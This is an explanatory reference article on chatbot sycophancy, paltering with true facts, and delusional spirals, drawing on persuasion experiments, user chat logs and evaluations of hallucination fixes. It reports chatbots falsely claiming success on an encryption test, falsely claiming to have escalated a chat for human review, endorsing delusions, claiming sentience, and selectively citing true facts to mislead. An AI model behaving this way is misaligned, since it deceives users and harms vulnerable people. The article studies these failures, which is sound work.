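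The instruction also covered reasoning, because the chatbot had to aim for "factual veracity/logical accuracy" as well as persuasion. A chatbot that met the standard of logical accuracy would not use true facts to support a false conclusion, so a rule that prohibited only false statements might have reduced the effect less.

### Paltering

Costello and colleagues think the remaining effect comes largely from paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which is making a false statement, and lying by omission, which is staying silent about something relevant.

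Their example is a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants her to think he has alternatives. He tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but Claire will probably conclude that someone else could take the job. He would have lied by commission if he had said he would happily hire three of the others, or by omission if he had said nothing when Claire remarked that he must have many good candidates.

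Rogers and colleagues expect paltering to be more effective than silence. A true statement can create a false belief, because people assume that a speaker mentions a fact for a good reason. Silence works only if the listener already has the false belief or fails to ask the right question.

Suppose a chatbot is told to use only accurate claims to persuade someone that the US government staged the 9/11 attacks. It could mention that in 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba. It could add that a third skyscraper, 7 World Trade Center, collapsed on the afternoon of 11 September 2001 although no plane had hit it. Both claims are true, but the chatbot could leave out that the Kennedy administration rejected the proposal and that federal investigators concluded the tower fell because of fires started by debris from one of the Twin Towers. Without those facts,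 the person would get a very different picture.

Paltering usually implies an intention to mislead. GPT-4o was instructed to persuade people of the conspiracy whether or not it was true, but the factual sycophant has no such aim. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of AI deception, covers both cases under "pragmatic distortion", which means technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what they imply. It separates strategic deception from behaviour that needs no goal, such as citing evidence selectively, and the factual sycophant belongs in the second group.

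### Accurate conversations that still persuaded

Arguing for the conspiracy raised belief even in the most accurate conversations, which suggests that false claims were not the main cause of the persuasion. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each study, Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The increase in the second study was almost the same as the average for all its conversations.

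This fits paltering, but there are other possible explanations. Another AI system produced the accuracy ratings, and they are averages, so even these conversations may have contained some false claims. Participants chose the theories themselves, and the accuracy of the chatbot's claims varied by topic, so some of the accurate conversations may have been about partly true theories. Believing those a little more would not have been a mistake. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it rests on only 94 to 132 conversations per study.

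### A persuader and a flatterer

In these studies, GPT-4o acted more like Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist than like a sycophant, because it argued for one side however the participant responded. A sycophant would probably have changed the average person's beliefs less, since its feedback loop has little time to develop in a conversation of at most ten messages. The studies also excluded people who were already convinced, and Costello and colleagues name the entrenchment of existing believers as a subject for future work.

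Truthfulness had a large but partial benefit in both the experiment and the simulation. The accuracy instruction reduced the average rise in belief by about 60%. In the simulation, at a sycophancy rate of 0.5, restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the rate of catastrophic spirals from about 31% to 6%. These reductions are not comparable, because the first is in an average change in belief and the second is in the frequency of an extreme outcome.

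When Costello and colleagues pooled these studies with a later one, people who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, whichever side the chatbot took, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. The finding on trust fits the model, where the naive user is an extreme case of trust because they are certain that the chatbot is impartial.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with about 1,500 people, that telling them before a conversation about policy that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. As with Orchinik and Rand's warning, though, the chatbot was trying to change people's minds rather than agree with them.

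### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. Costello and colleagues later added a fourth study, in which 1,272 people each talked to one of four models then among the most capable available. The models had their standard safeguards, but the researchers again told them they could invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy.

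| Model | Average change in belief (points) | Share of claims rated false | Conversations in which it argued for the conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% | 21% |

Three of the four models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. Among these three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. This shows that a chatbot can make far fewer false claims than another and still persuade people of a conspiracy at least as well. It does not show that accuracy makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the differences between the three were fairly small and the models differ in many other ways.

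GPT-5.2 usually did not follow its instructions. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Very few of its claims were false, but people's belief in the conspiracy fell mainly because GPT-5.2 argued against it.

The fourth study did not repeat the accuracy instruction, so it doesn't show how well newer models can mislead people using only true claims. Models that know more may be better at it, since the truth restriction protected simulated users less when the chatbot had more facts to choose from. But the extra facts would make little difference if a model behaved like GPT-5.2.

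In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about the conspiracy before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, the share of people willing to post in favour of the conspiracy rose by about 9 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. With Gemini 3 Pro, it did not clearly change. People may therefore be slower to act on a new belief than to report it, although nobody in the study published anything.

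### Checking one claim at a time

Costello and colleagues' method for measuring accuracy shows why paltering is hard to catch. They had GPT-4 split each of the chatbot's replies into factual claims. A second model with access to web search, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, then rated each claim on its own from 0 to 100. This works well for finding made-up claims, but it doesn't measure what the chatbot left out.

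Suppose 10 independent facts support a theory and 20 count against it, and each changes the odds by a factor of 3/2. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 30 ends up at about 58 to 1 against the theory. Someone who hears only the 10 supporting facts, and believes they are a random sample, ends up at about 58 to 1 in favour. These are this reference's own calculations. A checker that rates each claim separately would find no errors in either account.

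Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth (whether each claim is true) and global truth (whether the conclusion the claims support is true). *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts that the gap limits those methods. It cites Chan and colleagues, who observe that a logically sound claim can still mislead readers who infer more from it than the premises support. Splitting a text into single claims may worsen the problem, because the implication can come from how the claims are combined.

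Claim-by-claim checking is more useful when claims can imply little beyond what they state. *SoK* gives the example of VeriFin, which checks arithmetic claims about companies against their financial filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the competing methods accepted between 6 and 92.

An alternative is to judge the whole reply. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) asks an AI grader to look for several faults, including paltering, which the grader's instructions describe as technically true statements that intentionally leave out key context. But a grader can recognise an omission only if it knows, or can find out, what is missing. *RCMN* (2026) tested how well AI models understand misleading public messages when given only the claim and some context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message and what its author wanted to achieve, but they were much less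 reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

Supplying the missing context seems to work once it is known. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot correct it. Participants typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, and in the study with the accuracy instruction, belief also fell substantially after the correction. But the second chatbot had a large advantage because it could read both the earlier conversation and the first chatbot's instructions. An ordinary user of a sycophantic chatbot has no such help, and an outside checker would first have to notice that something was wrong.

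### Factual vaccine headlines on Facebook

Human fact-checkers face the same difficulty, and an estimate from Facebook suggests how much they can miss. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* republished an article under a headline saying that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. According to Michigan Public (2021), the article was factual and noted that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death. The medical examiner later said there was too little evidence to decide whether the vaccine had contributed.

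The headline encourages readers to infer a cause from the timing. Suppose one in 500 people of the doctor's age and health dies in a given year. If 10 million such people were vaccinated, about 770 would die within the next two weeks even if the vaccine were harmless, by this reference's own calculation. A newspaper could therefore find a true story like this one whether or not the vaccine was dangerous. The story is very weak evidence, but a reader who sees only the headline can't tell how many people were vaccinated without incident.

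Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of such stories in the journal *Science* in 2024. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

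Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged ones. But they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total, while the story about the doctor received 54.9 million by itself. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Study* that the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that encouraged scepticism lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gave a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" that this might mean about 3 million fewer people vaccinated.

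The 46-fold difference is between links that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation and links they had not, and some of the unflagged links may have contained false claims that nobody had checked. The estimate also relies on predicted changes in people's intention to get vaccinated, not on vaccination records. But several of the links with the largest estimated effects came from mainstream news organisations, and the most-viewed one was accurate.

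The study is relevant to how much removing false statements helps, but it doesn't test sycophancy because nobody chose these headlines to suit a particular reader's opinion. The flagged links did more damage per view but less in total because so few people saw them. Similarly, a chatbot's selective use of true facts could mislead people less per reply than an invented claim but do more harm overall if it happened often enough.

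## What chatbots said in recorded delusional conversations

Records of delusional spirals contain a lot of praise, many false statements and few clear cases of true facts selected to support the user's belief, though nobody has yet counted the selected facts. Restricting chatbots to true statements would remove only the false ones. It is hard to judge from counts alone how many spirals this would have prevented, because one false claim at a critical moment may matter more than many compliments.

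### Allan Brooks's three weeks

In May 2025 Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days. The New York Times obtained the whole transcript, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reproduces the newspaper's investigation. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce. His trust in it had grown because, he said, "I always felt like it was right", while the simulated naive user has that trust from the start.

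The conversation began with a question about pi. When Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks the chatbot went from fairly accurate to flattering at this point. It soon called another of Brooks's vague ideas "revolutionary". Such praise is hard to classify as true or false.

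Eight hours into the conversation, Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci. This is the clearest example in the published excerpts of a true fact presented selectively. Leonardo had no degree, but Brooks needed to know how often untrained people who think they have transformed mathematics turn out to be right.

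Brooks still wanted proof, and ChatGPT's false statements began to matter at this point. It wrote real programs to break standard encryption using his theory, made little progress, and still reported success. Brooks concluded that the world's computer security was in danger and started warning government agencies. When almost nobody answered, ChatGPT told him his findings were too serious for people to respond to. It also said a national security agency was probably watching him. When he asked what was happening, it replied "You're changing reality", according to Futurism.

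A truth restriction would probably have helped most at the encryption test. Brooks had asked for evidence that could have proved him wrong, and a truthful chatbot would have had to report failure or avoid the subject. But it could still have softened the failure. In one chat log that Moore and colleagues studied, a program failed to find a factor of a number, and the chatbot told the user that this "does not mean your idea is wrong", which is literally true.

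Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. The simulated sycophant would have supported his doubts instead, because it supports whatever opinion the user has just voiced. ChatGPT may have treated his questions as requests for comfort. It may also have been continuing the story that the conversation had built up, which is why Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors.

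The newspaper's test favours the second explanation. When it gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short excerpts from the conversation and asked each for the next reply, both responded much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his theory to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%", which broke his delusion.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. Adler found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature. ChatGPT made these claims after Brooks had recognised the delusion, so they can't have caused it, but they show how hard it would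 be for a user to spot such a falsehood. Adler also says that OpenAI had software that could detect the excessive validation, but had not connected it to the rest of its safety system.

### Eugene Torres

Torres, who thought he was living in a false universe, also had no history of mental illness. He followed ChatGPT's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Advice is neither true nor false, so a ban on false statements would not necessarily have stopped ChatGPT from giving it.

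The most dangerous reply, though, was plainly false. When Torres asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Torres and Brooks both kept spiralling after they began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them. Brooks may have done so partly because he took his suspicions back to the same chatbot.

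### Nineteen users' chat logs

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues examined a larger set of 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some volunteered through a survey and others came through the Human Line Project. Where the model was known, most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message. To check its coding, three people judged each of 20 messages per code. The table gives the main results for chatbot messages. One message can have several codes, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

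| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Gemini's labels that most human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Raised mystical or pseudoscientific themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
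| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Explained away counterevidence | 2.7% | No labels in the sample |

Praise and reassurance were more than twice as common as endorsement of a delusion, but false claims were not rare. Every participant's log contained at least five messages in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion, and all but one contained at least five claims of sentience. The figures for grand significance and misrepresented abilities are probably much too high, because the human raters rejected most of the labels they checked for these two categories.

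No code covers the selective use of true facts. The closest is the code for explaining away counterevidence, whose definition includes cherry-picking but also excuses and untestable claims. Its low rate doesn't show that selective truth was rare, because a chatbot that never mentions the counterevidence would not receive the code.

The researchers' summaries of individual cases show all three kinds of influence. One user came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another offered articles and friends' accounts as evidence against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence. In a third case, the chatbot mostly encouraged the user by echoing their statements about cosmology. Restricting the chatbot to true statements would have helped the first user most and the third least.

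### Influence in both directions

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate who influenced whom. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones and how quickly the effect faded. A half-life of two turns means half the effect remains after the affected speaker has taken two more turns.

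| Direction of influence | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

(The multipliers are this reference's own conversions from average log-odds.)

The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which supports the kind of loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded so fast that it was small on average.

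The simulation leaves out the strongest influence on average, which is the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier replies will keep supporting the delusion even when the user voices a doubt, as ChatGPT did with Brooks.

The simulation may therefore understate the danger of selected truths in long conversations. Suppose the factual sycophant, whenever it set out to validate, supported the side that most of its earlier replies had favoured. With two headlines per round, a naive user's chance of ever having a catastrophic spiral would rise from 6% to about 12% at π = 0.5, and from 15% to about 27% at π = 1. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

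The estimates are based on the order of messages, though, not on an experiment. A conversation about a delusional topic will tend to produce one delusional message after another whatever the cause, so some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may just reflect the topic. Mehta and colleagues didn't run an experiment because deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

### How newer models respond

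In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) published *DelusionEval*, which tests newer models on real conversations. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from 18 users' logs. They gave each model a conversation ending with one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which they did not feed back into the conversation. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed the behaviour the researchers had chosen the excerpt for.

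| Share of replies that | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured | 97.9% | 88.6% | 61.7% | 73.8% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Gave grand significance | 81.8% | 45.1% | 6.7% | 22.3% | 33.3% | 49.1% |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Endorsed a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |

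GPT-4o's replies when retested are a fairer baseline than the original replies, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the behaviour was frequent. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in about one reply in 80, compared with more than one in three for GPT-4o, but it still praised, encouraged or reassured the user in most replies.

This is what one would expect if developers had reduced false statements more than agreeableness. But the code for praise also covers sympathy for a distressed person, so GPT-5.4 could have a high rate without supporting the user's beliefs. The test doesn't measure whether a chatbot selects facts that support the user's beliefs, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 had become a factual sycophant. Progress also varied by company, with Grok 4.20 endorsing delusions more often than GPT-4o.

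Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 less safe. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the short excerpts and 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Another 100 messages of context raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown it. Results from the short excerpts may therefore understate how often these failures occur after weeks of conversation.

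The test also used the programming interface for software developers, whereas most people use an app or website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that this difference can matter a great deal. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing a vulnerable user, and had research assistants grade GPT-4o and GPT-5 as accessed both ways.

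GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more on the website. When both were tested on the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. When the researchers repeated a test through the same programming interface two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed, so results like these can go out of date quickly.

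### No comparison group

The 19 users came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study had no comparable logs from people who discussed physics or consciousness with the same chatbots and kept a sense of reality. Without such logs, we can't tell whether praise in 65% of messages was unusual or normal for GPT-4o. The two-way influence study and DelusionEval don't independently confirm the findings, because they draw on essentially the same people.

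Prior illness is another possible explanation. Researchers cited by Columbia Magazine suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious mental illness, and they see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. Professionals can disagree even with a complete transcript. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks's therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

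If a person was developing an illness anyway, removing the chatbot's false statements might have changed what they believed without preventing the episode. The logs contain no diagnoses or medical outcomes that could show whether this was the case.

### What the binary model leaves out

The simulated user has no feelings about the chatbot, but all 19 real users expressed romantic or platonic affection for theirs. After a message expressing romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages, though people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write such messages. Attachment could keep users talking and make them less receptive to contrary evidence from other people.

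Isolation could have a similar effect. In the University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*, an expert named Taylor warns that people who hide their chatbot use and paranoid ideas from others could get into deeper trouble than they would without AI. But telling someone doesn't always correct the belief. When Brooks told his best friend about his discovery, the friend replied, "You might be onto something!"

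The simulated user also never gets tired. Brooks skipped meals, slept less and used more cannabis as the conversation went on, all of which could have impaired his judgement. A true but misleading fact might affect someone in that state more than it would a rested person.

Role-play is difficult to fit into the model because a line spoken by a fictional character isn't a false report. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. In DelusionEval, the Qwen model's written reasoning often justified harmful replies as storytelling. If a chatbot were restricted to true statements but still allowed to write fiction, delusions could still develop this way.

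Finally, the model's user starts out thinking the false belief has a 50% chance of being true. Brooks surely did not start out thinking there was a 50% chance that he could break the internet's encryption. By this reference's own calculation, a user who started at one in a million would need 46 more misleading replies than accurate ones to reach 99% confidence, compared with 12 for a user who started at 50%. She would also almost never voice the false belief, so a chatbot that only supported her stated opinions would strengthen her disbelief. ChatGPT went beyond supporting Brooks's stated opinions by suggesting that his theory could be useful in cryptography and then inventing the successful test.

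## What fixes for hallucination leave in place

A chatbot that could not state falsehoods would never have told Brooks that his encryption test had succeeded. Developers can't guarantee that a chatbot will never state a falsehood, so they combine techniques that make false statements rarer. The main ones are searching for documents before answering, citing sources, training the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know, and checking its claims after it writes them. All four concern whether a statement is true or supported, so even if they work perfectly, a user can still get a one-sided selection of true statements.

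Suppose a user writes, "I think the flu shot is dangerous. What's the evidence?" A chatbot could reply that the United States stopped a swine flu vaccination campaign in 1976 after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, and that flu vaccines can cause severe allergic reactions. Both statements are true, but the reply would mislead the user if it left out that modern flu vaccines cause at most one or two extra cases of the syndrome per million doses, and that flu itself can cause it.

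### Searching before answering

Chandra and colleagues had retrieval-augmented generation in mind when they designed the factual sycophant. In this technique, software turns the user's message into a search query and adds the text of the documents it finds to the chatbot's input. The chatbot then relies less on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

Searching the web makes chatbots much more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC news published the same day. Four answered more than 90% correctly. On the questions about the United States and Canada, switching off web search lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. A chatbot that found the right article almost always gave the right answer. But searching can't guarantee that any single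 statement is true, because the chatbot may find the wrong article or misread the right one.

The user's opinion can affect how the query is worded, which results the chatbot opens, and which facts it uses. People's beliefs skew ordinary searches too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work by Leung and Urminsky on how people use search terms that reflect what they already believe, and so get a skewed sample of results. According to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, Sharma and colleagues found that searching through a chatbot can expose people to more one-sided information than conventional search does, particularly when the chatbot reinforces their existing view.

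Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots on questions altered to contain a false premise. One article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked for the same details about the six survivors. The four chatbots tested had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false premise 20% of the time, and GPT-5 accepted it 64% of the time.

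The researchers call this "sycophancy at the retrieval level" because the chatbot treats the user's version of events as fact and then gathers information that fits it. The term may be too strong, since each chatbot answered only 100 of these questions and the researchers didn't vary what the user believed. Some of the failures may have come from careless reading rather than a tendency to agree.

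Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did vary what the user believed. They wrote small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents and a question with a known answer. A model could search and open documents, taking up to eight actions in all, before answering. In some runs the user started by suggesting a wrong answer. They recorded how often the model answered correctly and how often its searches turned up at least one document supporting the correct answer. The table shows how much each rate fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

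| Model | Fall in correct answers (points) | Fall in searches that turned up counter-evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With the two GPT-5.6 models, the user's suggestion changed what the search found. This seriously limits any rule about how a chatbot writes its answer, since the chatbot can't report a document it never found. GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found counter-evidence about as often as before but gave more wrong answers. The larger Claude models were almost unaffected, so a search tool doesn't have to follow the user's opinion.

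The experiment used invented worlds with documents of about 17 words, which is very different from the web, and it measured wrong answers, not one-sided true ones. But it shows that a user's stated view can reduce the evidence available to a chatbot before it writes anything.

The order of the search results also mattered. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, rather than the one supporting the right answer, nine of the ten models in this test chose the wrong answer detectably more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one model. Giving a model all the evidence is possible with a handful of short documents, but not with everything published about flu vaccines.

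### Citing sources

A citation links a statement to a document so that the user can check whether the document supports it. Existing systems often cite documents that don't support the statement. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which read many web pages and write a long report. For the deep research systems, between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate.

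Better citations wouldn't help the user worried about the flu shot. The statement about 1976 could link to an official history of the campaign, and the statement about allergic reactions could link to the vaccine's leaflet. The links would probably make the reply more convincing, although they would support only the facts it includes.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore measured balance separately. They asked questions about debated topics, worded to favour one side, then labelled each statement in the answers as for, against or neutral towards that side. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, compared with 63.1% from YouChat and 94.8% from Copilot.

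The standard is lenient in that a single opposing sentence in a long report is enough to pass. It is also too strict, because it can fail an answer that is one-sided only because the evidence is. A one-sided answer may also disagree with the user. The figures therefore show that citing sources doesn't produce balance, but they don't show how often sycophancy caused the imbalance.

A citation can also hide an omission within a single source. If a safety review reports one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses, a chatbot could correctly cite it for the statement that the vaccine can cause the syndrome, but leave out the rate, which matters most. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes checking whether an answer preserves important relationships, such as the one between a side effect and its rate, as well as whether its citations support its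 wording. Its software can check records for this, but the researchers acknowledge that they would need people to label real answers to estimate how common these omissions are.

### Admitting uncertainty

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that chatbots make things up partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a chatbot that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits uncertainty.

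The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A chatbot that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain. Answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. A developer who wants a different threshold t can set the penalty to t ÷ (1 − t).

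This would have helped Brooks when he asked whether his theory worked. But the score depends only on how likely a statement is to be true. If the chatbot assigns a 95% probability both to the 1976 campaign having ended as described and to the modern risk being tiny, each statement earns 0.8 points on average, so the scoring gives the chatbot no reason to mention that the risk is tiny.

Letting a chatbot abstain could even make it easier to select facts that support the user's view. At π = 1, the factual sycophant caused more than twice as many catastrophic spirals when it could stay silent as when it had to report an unwelcome fact. A real chatbot might say "I'm not sure" about evidence against the user's view while stating the supporting evidence confidently. To prevent this, developers would have to check that the chatbot uses the same threshold for abstaining on welcome and unwelcome facts.

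### Checking claims after writing

The last safeguard checks the finished reply. In *DeepTRACE*, for example, software splits the reply into statements and makes two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites. For the other, an AI judge reads every source and marks which statements that source supports. Software can then flag the statements that no source supports, and a developer could have the chatbot correct or delete them.

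The result is only as reliable as the judge. On a sample of 100 decisions, the judge's labels correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the researchers call moderate agreement. Even a perfect judge would not flag the reply on flu shots.

The grids could also show what the chatbot left out. If it retrieved a large safety review and used nothing from it, the review's column would be empty. A developer could then check whether the facts in unused sources contradict the user more often than the facts in the reply do. This would catch cases where the chatbot retrieved contrary facts but left them out of its reply. It wouldn't catch the problem that Xiao and Yu found with GPT-5.6, where the contrary documents often were never retrieved.

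### What the 50% to 70% estimate measures

How much harm remains after hallucination is fixed depends on how often chatbots select facts to please the user. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate this rate at 50% to 70% for leading chatbots, based on SycEval, a test that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025.

SycEval measures something different from π. The researchers asked chatbots mathematical and medical questions, disputed their answers, and found that the chatbots changed their answers in about 58% of cases. But in 44% of all cases, the chatbot changed a wrong answer to a right one after a rebuttal that argued for the right one. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15%. A chatbot that accepts a valid correction may be agreeing too readily, or it may be responding to a good argument.

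In the model, by contrast, the user never disputes anything, and π describes how the chatbot chooses its replies. A chatbot could hold firm under pushback and still choose agreeable facts, or give way under pushback and otherwise choose facts impartially. The lower figure of 15% isn't an estimate of π either, but it shows how much depends on the choice. At π = 0.15, a naive user's chance of ever having a catastrophic spiral with a factual sycophant would be about 1.7% with two headlines and 6% with ten, compared with 6% and 30% at π = 0.5. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

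Other pushback tests give very different results, depending on how the user pushes and for how long:

- Asking only "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average across seven classification tasks, in work by Laban and colleagues that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites.
- Repeating the same false claim throughout a conversation got seven models to affirm it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses, according to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*.
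- In Huang (2026), *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, another AI model played a mistaken user who adapted their arguments for up to 25 turns. Every model gave in more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals had the strongest association with giving in.

A single sycophancy rate could not summarise these results. A model's rate also depends on the topic, and some claims, such as "a square has five sides", leave little room for doubt.

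### Measures closer to selection

The Pander Score does not use pushback. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) took 349 claims about the world and had AI models write 32 messages about each, some from users who seemed to believe the claim and some from users who seemed to doubt it. They removed messages that contained new evidence. Two AI judges then estimated how strongly each user seemed to believe the claim and how strongly the chatbot's reply supported it.

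The score is the slope of the second quantity against the first, measured in log-odds and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the chatbot's support for a claim doesn't depend on what the user thinks, and a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief. Suppose a chatbot gives a claim 50% support when the user is undecided. If she seems 90% sure, its support would rise to about 54% at a score of 7, 65% at a score of 28 and 82% at a score of 70, by this reference's own calculation.

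The August 2026 scores varied widely. In "conversation" messages, the user discusses a claim, and in "instruction" messages, they ask for a piece of work that assumes the claim is true.

| Model | Conversation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
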